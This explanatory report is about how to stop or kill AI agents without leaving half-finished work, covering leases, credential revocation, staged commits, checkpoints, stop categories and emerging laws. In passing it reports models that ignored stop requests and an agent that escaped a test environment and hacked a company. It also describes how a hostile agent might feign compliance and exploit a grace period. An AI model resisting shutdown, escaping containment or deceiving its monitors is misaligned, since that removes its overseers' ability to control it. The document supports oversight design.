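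Even revoking an agent's token immediately can fail to stop what the agent has started. Zhu and Wang point out that the agent may have already used the token to create another one, or to approve a job that doesn't check the token again when it runs. The operator has to revoke the additional tokens too, which is only possible if the company kept a record of them.

Revoking an agent's credentials can also hinder repairs. If the agent's key is the company's only key to the payment service, revoking it prevents the recovery program from looking up a refund or charging it back. The recovery program should therefore have its own credential.

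### Permission that has to be renewed

Raising an epoch or revoking a token works only if the change reaches the relevant services. A *keep-alive* design avoids this problem by giving the agent a *lease*, which is permission that expires unless someone renews it.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests building a keep-alive into data-centre chips. "Every minute, some message must come in", he explains in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), and a chip that doesn't receive it stops operating.

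The drawback is that a network failure looks the same as a decision to stop. If renewals can't get through, an agent that is working properly loses its permission, perhaps after refunding a customer but before deleting the duplicate account.

The length of the lease affects how often a network failure stops a sound agent by accident. Suppose each renewal gives the agent L seconds of authority, and the harness renews every R seconds. If the operator refuses to renew, the agent can act for at most L more seconds. If the network fails, the harness has at least L − R seconds to reconnect before the lease expires. With a 60-second lease renewed every 20 seconds, a faulty agent could do damage for up to a minute, and a sound agent can keep working through any outage shorter than 40 seconds. A ten-minute lease would cause fewer accidental stops, but a faulty agent could keep working for up to ten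 minutes.

The harness can make an accidental stop less harmful by planning for the end of the lease. Closing an account takes 16 seconds, so if a renewal fails, the harness should not start closing another account with less than 16 seconds left. The services should also check the expiry time, because a harness that freezes and resumes after its lease has ended might send a request before checking the clock.

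Keep-alives also create a shared point of failure. If a thousand agents renew their leases with the same server, an outage there stops all of them. With Nitzberg's chips, an outage could stop an entire data centre, including work unrelated to the agent that caused concern.

OpenAI gives its staff a similar default. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when an AI monitor alerts staff that an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, they are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Unlike a lease, this rule depends on someone carrying out the pause, although OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. If the account-closing agent kept working for the full 30 minutes, it could finish 112 accounts.

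### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

The security company CrowdStrike launched a product called AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, but descriptions of what it stops differ. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises that it ends malicious agents through the Falcon software installed on a customer's computers and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation. On the same page, the company warns that some of the features described may be unreleased.

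At launch, CrowdStrike's AI kill switch could only block an agent's access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). It does this at a *gateway*, a server that the agent's model requests pass through. CrowdStrike planned to add a way to end the agent's process soon but gave no date. Controls for cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers were still in development. This account is probably the more accurate one, since CrowdStrike itself said the launch provided control over model access and a "foundation" for wider containment.

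Blocking model access forces the model to stop. It could also stop sub-agents that would survive if their parent were killed, if they use the same gateway and the block includes them. But it doesn't interrupt a tool call in progress, delete a scheduled job, cancel a queued refund or revoke a key. An agent that can reach a model another way, such as by using a model on the same computer, could keep working.

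CrowdStrike's planned controls would go further. According to its press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), they would terminate an agent where it runs, block it from restarting and cut off its access to the corporate network. But requests that outside services had already accepted could still take effect. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls the product "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" because it might not reverse messages already sent or transactions already started.

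## Can an agent be built so that killing it is safe?

Killing an agent does the least harm if none of its work has taken effect yet. Suppose the account-closing agent prepares the refund, the deletion and the email, and a program releases them only after checking all three together. Killing the agent before the check would leave the customer's account untouched. Holding effects back like this is called *staging*. It extends the idea of a database transaction to files, messages and payments, which no single database controls.

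### How Cordon stages a task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that sits between the harness and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction:

1. The harness passes each tool call to Cordon, which links the call to the current task.
2. Cordon makes local changes, such as file edits, in *shadow state*, a private view of the workspace. The agent can read its own edits there, but they don't appear in the real workspace.
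3. Cordon puts outward actions, such as messages and requests to other services, in an outbox, each with an idempotency key.
4. It keeps a recovery log, and a record of which earlier results led to each change or message.
5. At the end of the task, it *validates* all of this together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the system's policies.
6. If the work passes, Cordon commits it by copying the changes into the real workspace and releasing the messages. If not, it aborts and discards both.

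Just before committing, Cordon also writes a *manifest*, a list of everything it is about to change or send. After a crash, the next step depends on how far the transaction had got:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that any command ran | Aborts |
| Running, with some commands recorded | Leaves the transaction for a person to review |
| Validating | Validates again |
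| Committing | Finishes if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| Committed or aborted | Deals only with messages still in the outbox |

Most kills of a busy agent would fall in the second row, where Cordon doesn't discard the work automatically because it can't determine how far a command got. The real workspace should still be untouched, so the reviewer can usually discard the work. This is much easier than repairing a half-closed account, but a company that often kills agents would need someone to do these reviews.

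Cordon keeps its records in a local service that runs separately from the harness, so killing only the harness leaves the service running and the transaction still open.

### What the tests say about killing

Chen and colleagues' main test of Cordon covered policy violations. They built 45 workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. The existing defences blocked 14, missed 26 and detected five too late, while Cordon blocked all 45.

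Each existing defence was tested on only its own five workflows, so a company that combined several might block more than 14. The result also depends on Cordon detecting a harmful action, which a safe kill doesn't require. Cordon was still holding the harmful action when it made its decision, so killing the agent before then would presumably have prevented the harm too, whether or not any policy covered the action.

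A second test is closer to the question. Chen and colleagues scripted five failures without using a model. In each, a program made a bad change, undid it, and checked whether the work could continue. They compared Cordon with three ways of undoing changes in Git:

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median time for the whole trial | File differences left | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
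| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Cordon does most of its bookkeeping before a rollback, which makes the rollback fast but made its trials longer overall. Its clean result matters more than its speed. Git's restore and reset commands left untracked files behind, and even the most thorough Git method didn't restore changed file permissions.

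But Cordon was running normally throughout and carried out each rollback itself. Chen and colleagues report no test in which they killed the agent or Cordon, so there is no published evidence that the recovery rules in the first table work.

Staging didn't noticeably harm ordinary work. On a subset of one standard benchmark, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of another, it scored 100% both ways. But like Khan's SoundGate, Cordon controls only what passes through it.

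### Actions whose replies the agent needs

An agent often can't plan its next step until it has the real reply to the last one. A travel-booking agent that has only queued a flight booking doesn't know whether the flight has seats, so it can't sensibly choose a hotel.

*Atomix*, a system by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, deals with this by treating actions differently according to whether they can be undone:

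| Kind of action | Example | When it runs | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Reserving a hotel | At once | The real reply |
| Easy to hold back | Writing a local file | At commit | A notice that the change is staged |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | At commit | A notice that the action is queued |

In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix runs the reservations immediately, and they return real confirmations, but it holds the email. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

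This lets the agent plan, but it gives up some of the safety that staging was meant to provide. If someone kills the agent after it reserves the hotel, somebody has to cancel the reservation, possibly for a fee.

The email is better protected. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which something went wrong and the agent should not have sent its email:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
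| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Saga with compensations | 400 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |

Two other methods that hold messages back also sent none, though they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email, Atomix sent 300 of the 500. The protection therefore depends on a developer labelling every tool correctly, and a payment wrongly labelled "reversible" would go out immediately.

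In a test on customer-service tasks for a shop, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and restoring a checkpoint completed 16, so neither was clearly better. The other methods completed at most two. In a separate run, every fault lost the reply after the action had taken effect, which is also what a badly timed kill does. With a 10% chance of such a fault, Atomix completed 63% of tasks cleanly, compared with 30% for an agent without protection.

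The program running Atomix survived all these faults. Atomix tests crash recovery only with *unit tests*, small tests of individual pieces of code, and doesn't claim to perform every action exactly once after a crash.

Some limits don't depend on the system. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that better planning cannot unsend an email. They suggest changing the tools to add ways to reverse actions and to move irreversible steps later in the task.

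### A kill during the commit

Staging moves the dangerous moment to the commit but doesn't remove it. During the commit, the program has to release several effects one after another, and a kill can come between any two of them, or between an action and its record.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested whether it matters if a program records an action before or after taking it. They built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and caused a failure between the two steps. When the program acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96, usually because the program repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, usually because it skipped an action that had never happened.

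The rates are high because every failure came at the worst moment, so they don't predict how often these mistakes happen in practice. They do show that changing the order only changes which mistake occurs. Wu and colleagues recommend remedies described earlier, including transactions and idempotency guarantees.

Even these measures can't guarantee that two or more irreversible actions will either all happen or all not happen. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that Atomix has to release them one at a time. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and reports which actions took effect. Only the outside services could prevent this partial result, by supporting something like two-phase commit, and most don't.

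After a crash, Cordon resends a message it may already have sent only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The ordinary outbox described earlier resends when the outcome is unknown, which risks a duplicate. Cordon's rule is safer for a large payment without an idempotency key, but not for a notice that an account has closed, because the notice might never be sent.

### How much to hold back at once

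Staging is harder for long tasks. Suppose an agent has to close 100 accounts, and each takes 16 seconds. If the whole batch were one transaction, no customer would receive a refund for about 27 minutes, and a kill near the end would discard almost all the work. Making each account its own transaction would limit the loss to at most one account's work.

Smaller transactions are worse, though, when the agent is doing the wrong thing. If it had chosen the wrong customers, killing it before a single large commit would prevent every wrongful closure, whereas with one transaction per account, the accounts already closed would stay closed. So a batch that a person can review before the commit suits work that is risky and not urgent, and small transactions suit work that is routine or that customers are waiting for.

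Cordon uses the delegated task as its unit, and a task may last for many turns, so a developer would have to define each account as a separate task. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend using the smallest group of actions that must succeed or fail together as the unit, and advise against putting a whole long workflow in one transaction.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses even smaller units. Its agent analyses data in short cycles. In each cycle, it explores the data with read-only code, runs an analysis, and checks the result. If the result passes, the agent adds it to its workspace and memory. If it fails, the agent discards the attempt and tries again, at most twice.

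On 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, while Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same model. However, the agent needed more than twice as many steps of code. In one of the six subject areas, leaving failed attempts in the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. This suggests that the remains of an unfinished attempt can mislead the agent that takes over, which is a reason to clean up after a kill even when no customer is affected.

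### Keeping the good work

Zhai and colleagues object to treating an agent's run as a transaction. They argue that a user who notices a mistake halfway through must either wait for a wrong result or interrupt and lose everything. They would rather let the agent undo only the part that conflicts with the user's new instructions.

Their method sorts actions into the three classes described earlier (reversible, compensable and irreversible) and a fourth for actions that only read. They call the fourth class "idempotent", using the word more narrowly than usual. When a new instruction arrives, the agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The agent keeps the actions before that one, undoes or compensates for the rest as far as possible, and makes a new plan.

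Going back less far than the rule requires would leave the conflicting action in place, and going back further would discard good work and might require more compensation. In one of their runs, an agent had done eight steps of preparation and sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent kept the eight steps, compensated for the proposal and planned again from there.

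Zhai and colleagues compared their method with starting over, using simulated tools. Their method discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, while starting over discarded 11.41. A model acting as judge scored the results similarly, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

The test favoured the method, because each new instruction contradicted the first hard-to-undo action and arrived immediately after it, so there was only about one action to discard. In runs that varied the timing and used a scripted stand-in for the model, the waste rose to about two actions for the instructions that arrived latest, still well below the 7.67 for starting over.

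The same rule could help after a kill. If the agent had correctly listed 100 duplicate accounts and then refunded the wrong person, the company could keep the list and undo the work from the bad refund onwards. But someone would have to identify the first mistake, and the list would have to survive the kill.

An agent that returns to a checkpoint can also forget why it did so. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the agent's lessons separately from its checkpoints. The system returns the environment and the conversation to an earlier point but keeps the goal, facts about the environment, a history of past attempts, and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. For example, "Ann has been refunded" might no longer be true after a rollback,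 though "Customers with disputed charges must keep their accounts" would still be useful.

With three models, this system's average task completion rate was between 3.04 and 6.57 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The tasks included simulated household chores, science experiments and general research questions. On the science tasks, one model succeeded 76.8% of the time with the full system, 70.5% when it kept lessons without going back, and 69.4% when it went back without keeping lessons.

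The lessons help a killed agent only if the harness has saved them. Yu and colleagues' system adds new facts when it reviews its progress every few steps, and explains a failure only when it decides to go back, so a kill can come before it does either. After a restart, the harness could instead ask the model to draw the lessons from the saved log.

| Work | What it restores | What it keeps | What it measured |
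|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Workspace and memory after the last checked cycle | Checked results | Scores on data analysis |
| Zhai and colleagues | The situation before the first conflicting action, as far as possible | All earlier work | Discarded actions and quality of the result |
| Yu and colleagues | Environment and conversation at a chosen checkpoint | Lessons from the abandoned attempt | Tasks completed |

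None of the three experiments killed an agent partway through a task, and none involved repairing effects on real customers or services.

### Checkpoints of the whole machine

Keeping good work requires checkpoints that contain everything the agent will need. Wu and colleagues examined what several products save:

| What the checkpoint covers | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's own record of the conversation and progress | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files and running programs |
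| Project files | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, and sometimes the matching conversation |
| Files and memory of an isolated machine | E2B | Anything stored outside that machine |

They ran 347 tasks on each of these five systems and restored a random checkpoint. In 67% of the runs, the restored agent lacked some internal state that mattered to the task. This never happened with E2B, which saves the files and memory of its *sandbox*, the isolated machine where the agent works. The restored agent had forgotten an outside effect in only 2.3% of runs, but few of the tasks had outside effects.

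Files and memory need to be restored to the same point. If only the files are restored, a running program may still rely on a file that no longer exists. If only the memory is restored, the program may find files it hasn't created yet. Saving both used to be slow. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that E2B took about 1.1 seconds to save a checkpoint and 0.4 seconds to restore one.

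Their own system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed. After each action, it freezes the current layer of files and adds an empty layer on top for new changes. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, from which it can quickly start another. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds, which DeltaBox does while the agent waits for the model, and returning to a saved state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average.

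DeltaBox is designed for agents that try many solutions and abandon most of them, but its fast saves would also help when an agent is killed. If the agent doesn't have to wait for a save, the harness can save after every step, and a kill loses at most one step of local work. However, the fast copy is in the machine's memory, and DeltaBox writes a slower copy to disk in the background, so a power cut just after a step could presumably still lose that step.

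### Changes by other people

The longer an agent holds its effects back, the more likely someone else is to change the data it relied on. The account-closing agent might check an account at second 3, and the customer might dispute a charge at second 10. The planned deletion would then be wrong by the time the program commits it.

Atomix gives every resource a version number and records the number when the agent reads it. If the number has changed by the time of the commit, Atomix aborts and tries again with the new data. In a test where four agents worked on the same orders, unprotected agents made about five conflicting changes per run, and agents using Atomix made none. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds for each other.

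A version check can be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to put a saved copy of some data into use once the copy has passed a check. A routine audit note and a failed check both change the copy's version number, but only the failed check makes the plan unsafe. For the account closure, a disputed charge should block the deletion, but a corrected phone number shouldn't. A better check tests the condition that matters, such as "this customer has no open dispute", immediately before the commit. The developer has to list every such condition, and a forgotten one would let a bad deletion through.

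### Closing an account with staged effects

The account closure can use these ideas without adding much time. The model plans all three actions first, and the harness replies to each with "queued". This takes the same 14 seconds of thinking as before. A separate program then checks that the customer still has no open dispute and begins the commit. (For simplicity, assume that the check is instant.)

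The program sends the refund first, using an idempotency key it has already saved, and waits for the real reply. If the payment service refuses, the program stops there and the model can make a new plan. If the refund succeeds, the program deletes the row and adds the email to an outbox in a single database transaction, after which the email goes out.

| The kill arrives | What is left | What recovery does |
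|---|---|---|
| Second 0 to 14 | Nothing outside the agent | Discards the plan |
| Second 14 to 15 | A refund with an unknown outcome | Sends the request again with the same key |
| Second 15 to 15.2 | A refund, and possibly an account that is still open | Completes the deletion or charges the refund back |
| Second 15.2 to 16 | A closed account and an email that may not have gone out | Sends the email, perhaps for the second time |

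In the original version, the account was half closed from second 6 to second 16, so a kill at a random moment had a 63% chance of leaving it that way. Staging lowers the chance to about 13%. The database transaction and the outbox protect the deletion and the email, though the email may still arrive late or twice.

The refund is still vulnerable to a kill because no database transaction can include the payment service. The refund has to come before the deletion, since the company shouldn't delete an account whose refund might fail. Retrying the refund with the saved key is safe only until the key expires.

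This arrangement also assumes that the model needs to know only whether the refund succeeded. If the email has to quote a reference number, the program can fill it in. But if the payment service might return only part of the money and the model would have to decide what to do about the rest, the harness has to send the refund at second 6. The deletion and the email can still wait, but a kill in the next nine seconds could leave a customer with a refund and an open account.

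## Which stop should be used when, and what do standards and laws require?

The choice between asking an agent to stop and killing it depends on how much harm the agent would do while stopping and how much repair a kill would require. Staging actions reduces the repair needed, but many agents send each action as soon as the model requests it. Their operators can estimate both amounts from the timings of the agent's work.

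### A stop at a random moment

In its original version, without staging, the account-closing agent takes 16 seconds per account. Suppose a stop arrives at a random moment, with every moment equally likely. The operator could choose among three policies:

| Policy | A call has an unknown outcome | The account may be half closed | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill at once | 12.5% | 62.5% | 0 s | 0 s |
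| Finish the current tool call, but drop any model request | 0% | 57.5% | 0.05 s | 1 s |
| Finish any account whose refund has begun | 0% | 0% | 3.1 s | 10 s |

The refund, the deletion and the email together take 2 of the 16 seconds, so a kill has a 12.5% chance of interrupting one of them. As before, the account may be half closed from second 6 to second 16, which is 62.5% of the time.

Finishing the current tool call removes the unknown outcomes, but it rescues an account only if the stop arrives during the email. Stops between seconds 6 and 15.2 still leave the account half closed, and those 9.2 seconds are 57.5% of the total. The wait is short because usually no call is in progress. A stop has a d/16 chance of arriving during a call that lasts d seconds, and then waits d/2 seconds on average, so the mean wait is:

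(1² + 0.2² + 0.8²) / (2 × 16) ≈ 0.05 s

Many graceful stops in agent frameworks work roughly this way. They cost almost nothing, but they protect the call and not the task.

To protect the task, the harness has to finish processing any account whose refund has begun. A stop before second 6 takes effect immediately because the account is still unchanged. The other 62.5% of stops wait five seconds on average, so the mean wait over all stops is 3.1 seconds. This policy works only if the harness treats the three calls as a group and none of the remaining calls fail.

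### When to ask first

Whether those few seconds are worth waiting depends on how much harm the agent does in the meantime. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the agent complies within the grace period
- *Ck* be the average cost of cleaning up after a kill
- *Cg* be the average cost of cleaning up after a clean stop
- *r* be the harm the agent does per second while it is still running
- *T* be the average time until it stops, whether by complying or because the grace period has run out

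Killing the agent at once costs Ck. Asking first costs Cg if the agent complies and Ck if it doesn't, plus the harm done while waiting:

pCg + (1 − p)Ck + rT

Asking first is cheaper when this is less than Ck, which simplifies to:

p(Ck − Cg) > rT

Suppose the agent is closing the right accounts, but its database queries are slowing down the company's online shop, which is losing sales. Sorting out a half-closed account takes $64 of staff time, and a clean stop leaves nothing to sort out. A kill has a 62.5% chance of leaving an account half closed, so Ck − Cg is $40. The operator allows a grace period of 10 seconds, and the agent complies 90% of the time. (The costs and the 90% are invented.) Then:

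T = 0.9 × 3.125 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 3.81 s

r = 0.9 × $40 / 3.81 ≈ $9.4 per second

The operator should ask the agent to stop before killing it if the shop is losing less than $9.4 per second. Above that rate, killing the agent without asking is cheaper, even though someone will probably have to repair an account.

The threshold depends heavily on compliance, because an agent that ignores the request uses up the whole grace period and still has to be killed:

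| Chance of compliance | Average time to stop | Ask first if the harm per second is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.2 s | $12.4 |
| 90% | 3.8 s | $9.4 |
| 50% | 6.6 s | $3.0 |
| 10% | 9.3 s | $0.43 |

In the tests described earlier, some models never stopped when asked, so the stop request should go to the harness, which is more likely to carry it out.

Halving the grace period is a poor compromise. At $5 of harm per second, asking first saves about $17 on average with a 10-second grace period, but only about $5 with a five-second one. The shorter period cuts off half of the accounts the agent was finishing, after the company has paid for five seconds of waiting. A period longer than 10 seconds doesn't help, apart from a small margin for slow replies, because a working agent would have finished by then.

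A better compromise is to let the agent finish only its current tool call. This lowers the chance of a half-closed account by 5 percentage points, which is worth $3.20. With a one-second grace period, T falls to about 0.15 seconds and the threshold rises to about $20 per second. So the operator should let the agent finish the account when the harm is below about $9 per second, let it finish only the current call between $9 and $20, and kill it above $20. The $20 limit would be higher if the calculation included the cost of investigating unknown outcomes.

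### What the rule assumes

The rule is only as good as its assumptions:

- *A kill works immediately.* If orphans keep slowing the shop down, the kill doesn't end the harm.
- *Harm builds up at a steady rate.* The rule doesn't fit an agent that is harmless for nine seconds and then deletes a database.
- *A kill costs the same before and after the grace period.* This is roughly true if an agent that ignores the request simply carries on closing accounts.
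- *The request itself changes nothing.* The agent either stops or continues as before.
- *Only the average matters.* A company that couldn't survive the worst case should give it more weight than the average does.

The clean-up costs also depend on what is wrong with the agent. If it has chosen the wrong customer, finishing the account adds to the damage. Cg is then larger than Ck, so the left side of the inequality is negative and waiting for the agent to finish the account isn't worthwhile, however slowly the harm builds up. Waiting up to a second for a refund in progress may still be worthwhile, because it avoids leaving the refund's outcome unknown.

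Summer Yue's inbox was a similar case. The agent's work consisted of deleting email she wanted to keep, so there was nothing worth finishing.

Most of the assumptions fail for an agent suspected of being hostile, such as one that an attacker has taken over. A request to stop would warn the agent, which could then use the grace period to send refunds to an accomplice, copy credentials or delete logs. This would increase both the harm per second and the work needed to clean up. Past compliance doesn't show that the agent will comply now, since it may have complied in tests only to avoid suspicion, and even if it appears to stop cleanly, it may have left hidden damage.

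A small suspicion that the agent is hostile is enough to change the decision. In the example, asking first saves at most $36 (90% of $40). If a hostile agent could do $10,000 of damage during the grace period, a 0.4% chance that the agent is hostile would cancel that saving.

### An order of escalation

For an agent that is merely faulty or no longer needed, an operator can escalate in this order:

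1. *Prevent new work.* Suspend the agent's schedule and turn off automatic restarts, or a killed agent may come back within seconds.
2. *Ask the harness to stop* at the end of the current account, with a deadline.
3. *Cancel the run* at the deadline. The harness drops any model request and gives the current tool call about a second to finish.
4. *Withdraw the agent's authority* by raising its epoch at the payment gateway or revoking its credentials.
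5. *Kill the whole container*, so that the harness's child processes end too.
6. *Check what is left*, including queued messages, sub-agents on other machines and calls with unknown outcomes, before restarting anything.

The operator withdraws the agent's authority only after the deadline because the agent needs it to finish its work during the grace period. If the operator revoked the agent's credentials at second 9, the database would reject the deletion, and the account would stay half closed.

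A program outside the harness should keep the timer and carry out the later steps, because a frozen harness can't do either. The steps should also follow automatically, because an operator who has to confirm each one may hesitate, and the delay adds to the harm.

If an operator suspects an agent is hostile, they should skip the stop request and the grace period. Killing the agent at once is safe but destroys the contents of its memory, which might show what it was doing. Freezing it first preserves the memory. `docker pause` suspends every process in a container, and the processes can't block it. The operator can then revoke the agent's credentials, copy its memory and disk, and kill it. Neither freezing nor killing the agent stops sub-agents on other machines or requests it has already sent.

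There are also ordinary reasons to kill an agent without first asking it to stop. Its harness may be frozen, so p is close to zero. Or the developer may have staged the agent's work and tested recovery, so a kill leaves almost nothing to clean up and waiting would gain little.

Few people could work out an inequality while an agent is deleting their email, so the developer should do the calculation in advance and provide two controls, one that stops the agent after the current account and one that kills it. Anyone unsure which to use can kill the agent.

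### Stop categories for machinery

Designers of industrial machines have faced the same choice for decades. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories*. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop that immediately cuts power to the machine's motors and other moving parts. Category 1 is a controlled stop that keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then cuts it. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards.

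| Category | For a machine | Closest equivalent for an agent | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | SIGKILL | Yes |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | A request, a grace period, then SIGKILL | Yes |
| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | End the turn, but leave the harness running with its credentials | No |

The limit on emergency stops comes from another standard, ISO 13850, whose first edition, *Safety of machinery* (1996), requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has the same two categories. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, category 2 is only for changing a machine's operating mode.

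By this standard, many agents have no emergency stop. The stop button in a typical agent program ends the turn and leaves the harness ready for the next message, so it is closest to a category 2 stop. A graceful stop with no deadline doesn't qualify as category 1 either, because the power may never go off.

The controlled part of a category 1 stop may not be reliable enough to protect anyone. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for its motor controls, describes that part as "not safety-relevant". Likewise, a grace period for an agent may save some work, but safety should depend only on the kill that follows.

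The comparison fails on how quickly each stop works. A heavy machine that loses power can coast for some time, and the same help page warns people to stay out of its way until it stops. Braking under power can therefore stop a machine faster. For an agent, a kill is nearly always faster, so the argument for a controlled stop rests only on the unfinished work. Requests the agent sent before the kill may still take effect, much as a machine coasts after losing power.

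ISO 13850 doesn't apply to software agents, but several of its other rules would suit them:

- *The emergency stop must work at all times and override everything else.* A button that depends on the harness fails this test whenever the harness freezes.
- *Pressing it must not require any thought about the consequences.* The designer has to make the stop safe in advance, because the person pressing the button has no time to consider its effects.
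- *It must not create new hazards.* The standard notes that some equipment may need to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while a machine cuts it. For an agent, this could be the program that charges back mistaken refunds.
- *Someone must reset it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine.* A platform that automatically restarts a killed agent breaks this rule.
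- *It must not replace other safeguards.* An agent with a good kill switch still needs limits on what it can spend or delete.

ISO defines an emergency stop as a way to prevent or reduce harm to people, machinery or "work in progress". Designers of the stop should therefore consider unfinished work, even though the person who presses the button doesn't have to.

The 1996 edition also requires machines with a pull-rope emergency stop to stop if the rope breaks. Similarly, an agent with a lease stops if the lease isn't renewed.

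### "A safe state" in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

This wording covers both whether the system halts and what state it is left in. A request that the system could ignore would not reliably halt it. A kill that left a customer's record half changed might halt the system without leaving it in a safe state. A request followed by a kill, with recovery code for whatever the kill interrupts, would probably satisfy both parts.

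However, the article doesn't define "safe state", and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It also lets the *provider*, which develops the system, either build in oversight measures or specify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. A written procedure for stopping an agent could therefore be enough in some cases.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, similarly interprets the article's stop requirement as a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which isn't legally binding. The safe state depends on the system. In one of the guideline's two running examples, a smart insulin pump, switching off the pump would prevent an overdose but could leave a patient without insulin, so the safe state might be a fixed dose that a doctor has approved. The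 guideline refers to a European technical standard, prEN 18229-1, that was still in development in December 2025.

Unfinished standards were also the main reason the EU postponed these rules. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force a few days earlier, on 27 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

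| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030 |

As of December 2026, the Act doesn't yet require a stop button on any high-risk system. Some systems may be exempt for longer. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully put a particular model of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

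The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules and into the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for such AI to that regulation. An AI system that controls a factory robot will therefore get its stop requirements mainly from machinery law.

The account-closing agent would probably fall outside Article 14, because Cooley doesn't list closing duplicate customer accounts as a high-risk use. An agent that rejected job applicants would probably be covered, and a safe state for it might mean that every rejection sent to an applicant has been recorded.

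### The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. They did so after an agent built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The bill covers the largest developers and leaves most companies that run agents alone. Under the text on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to:

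- stop the system's *inference*, the computation that produces its output
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

All four are forced stops for the model. Suspending one account is the most precise, since it could stop a single company's agents without affecting anyone else's.

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, but throttling isn't on the bill's mandatory list. It is one of several milder measures that the Department of Homeland Security must consider when it writes the detailed rules, so the department could leave it out.

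Throttling would be useful for agents because it reduces harm without interrupting a task. If the model ran at half speed, the account-closing agent would take 30 seconds per account instead of 16, so a faulty agent would do damage at about half the rate. However, each account would be half closed for 18 seconds instead of 10, because the model would take longer between the refund and the email.

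The department could also order a company to act after a *covered incident*. The bill's definition includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
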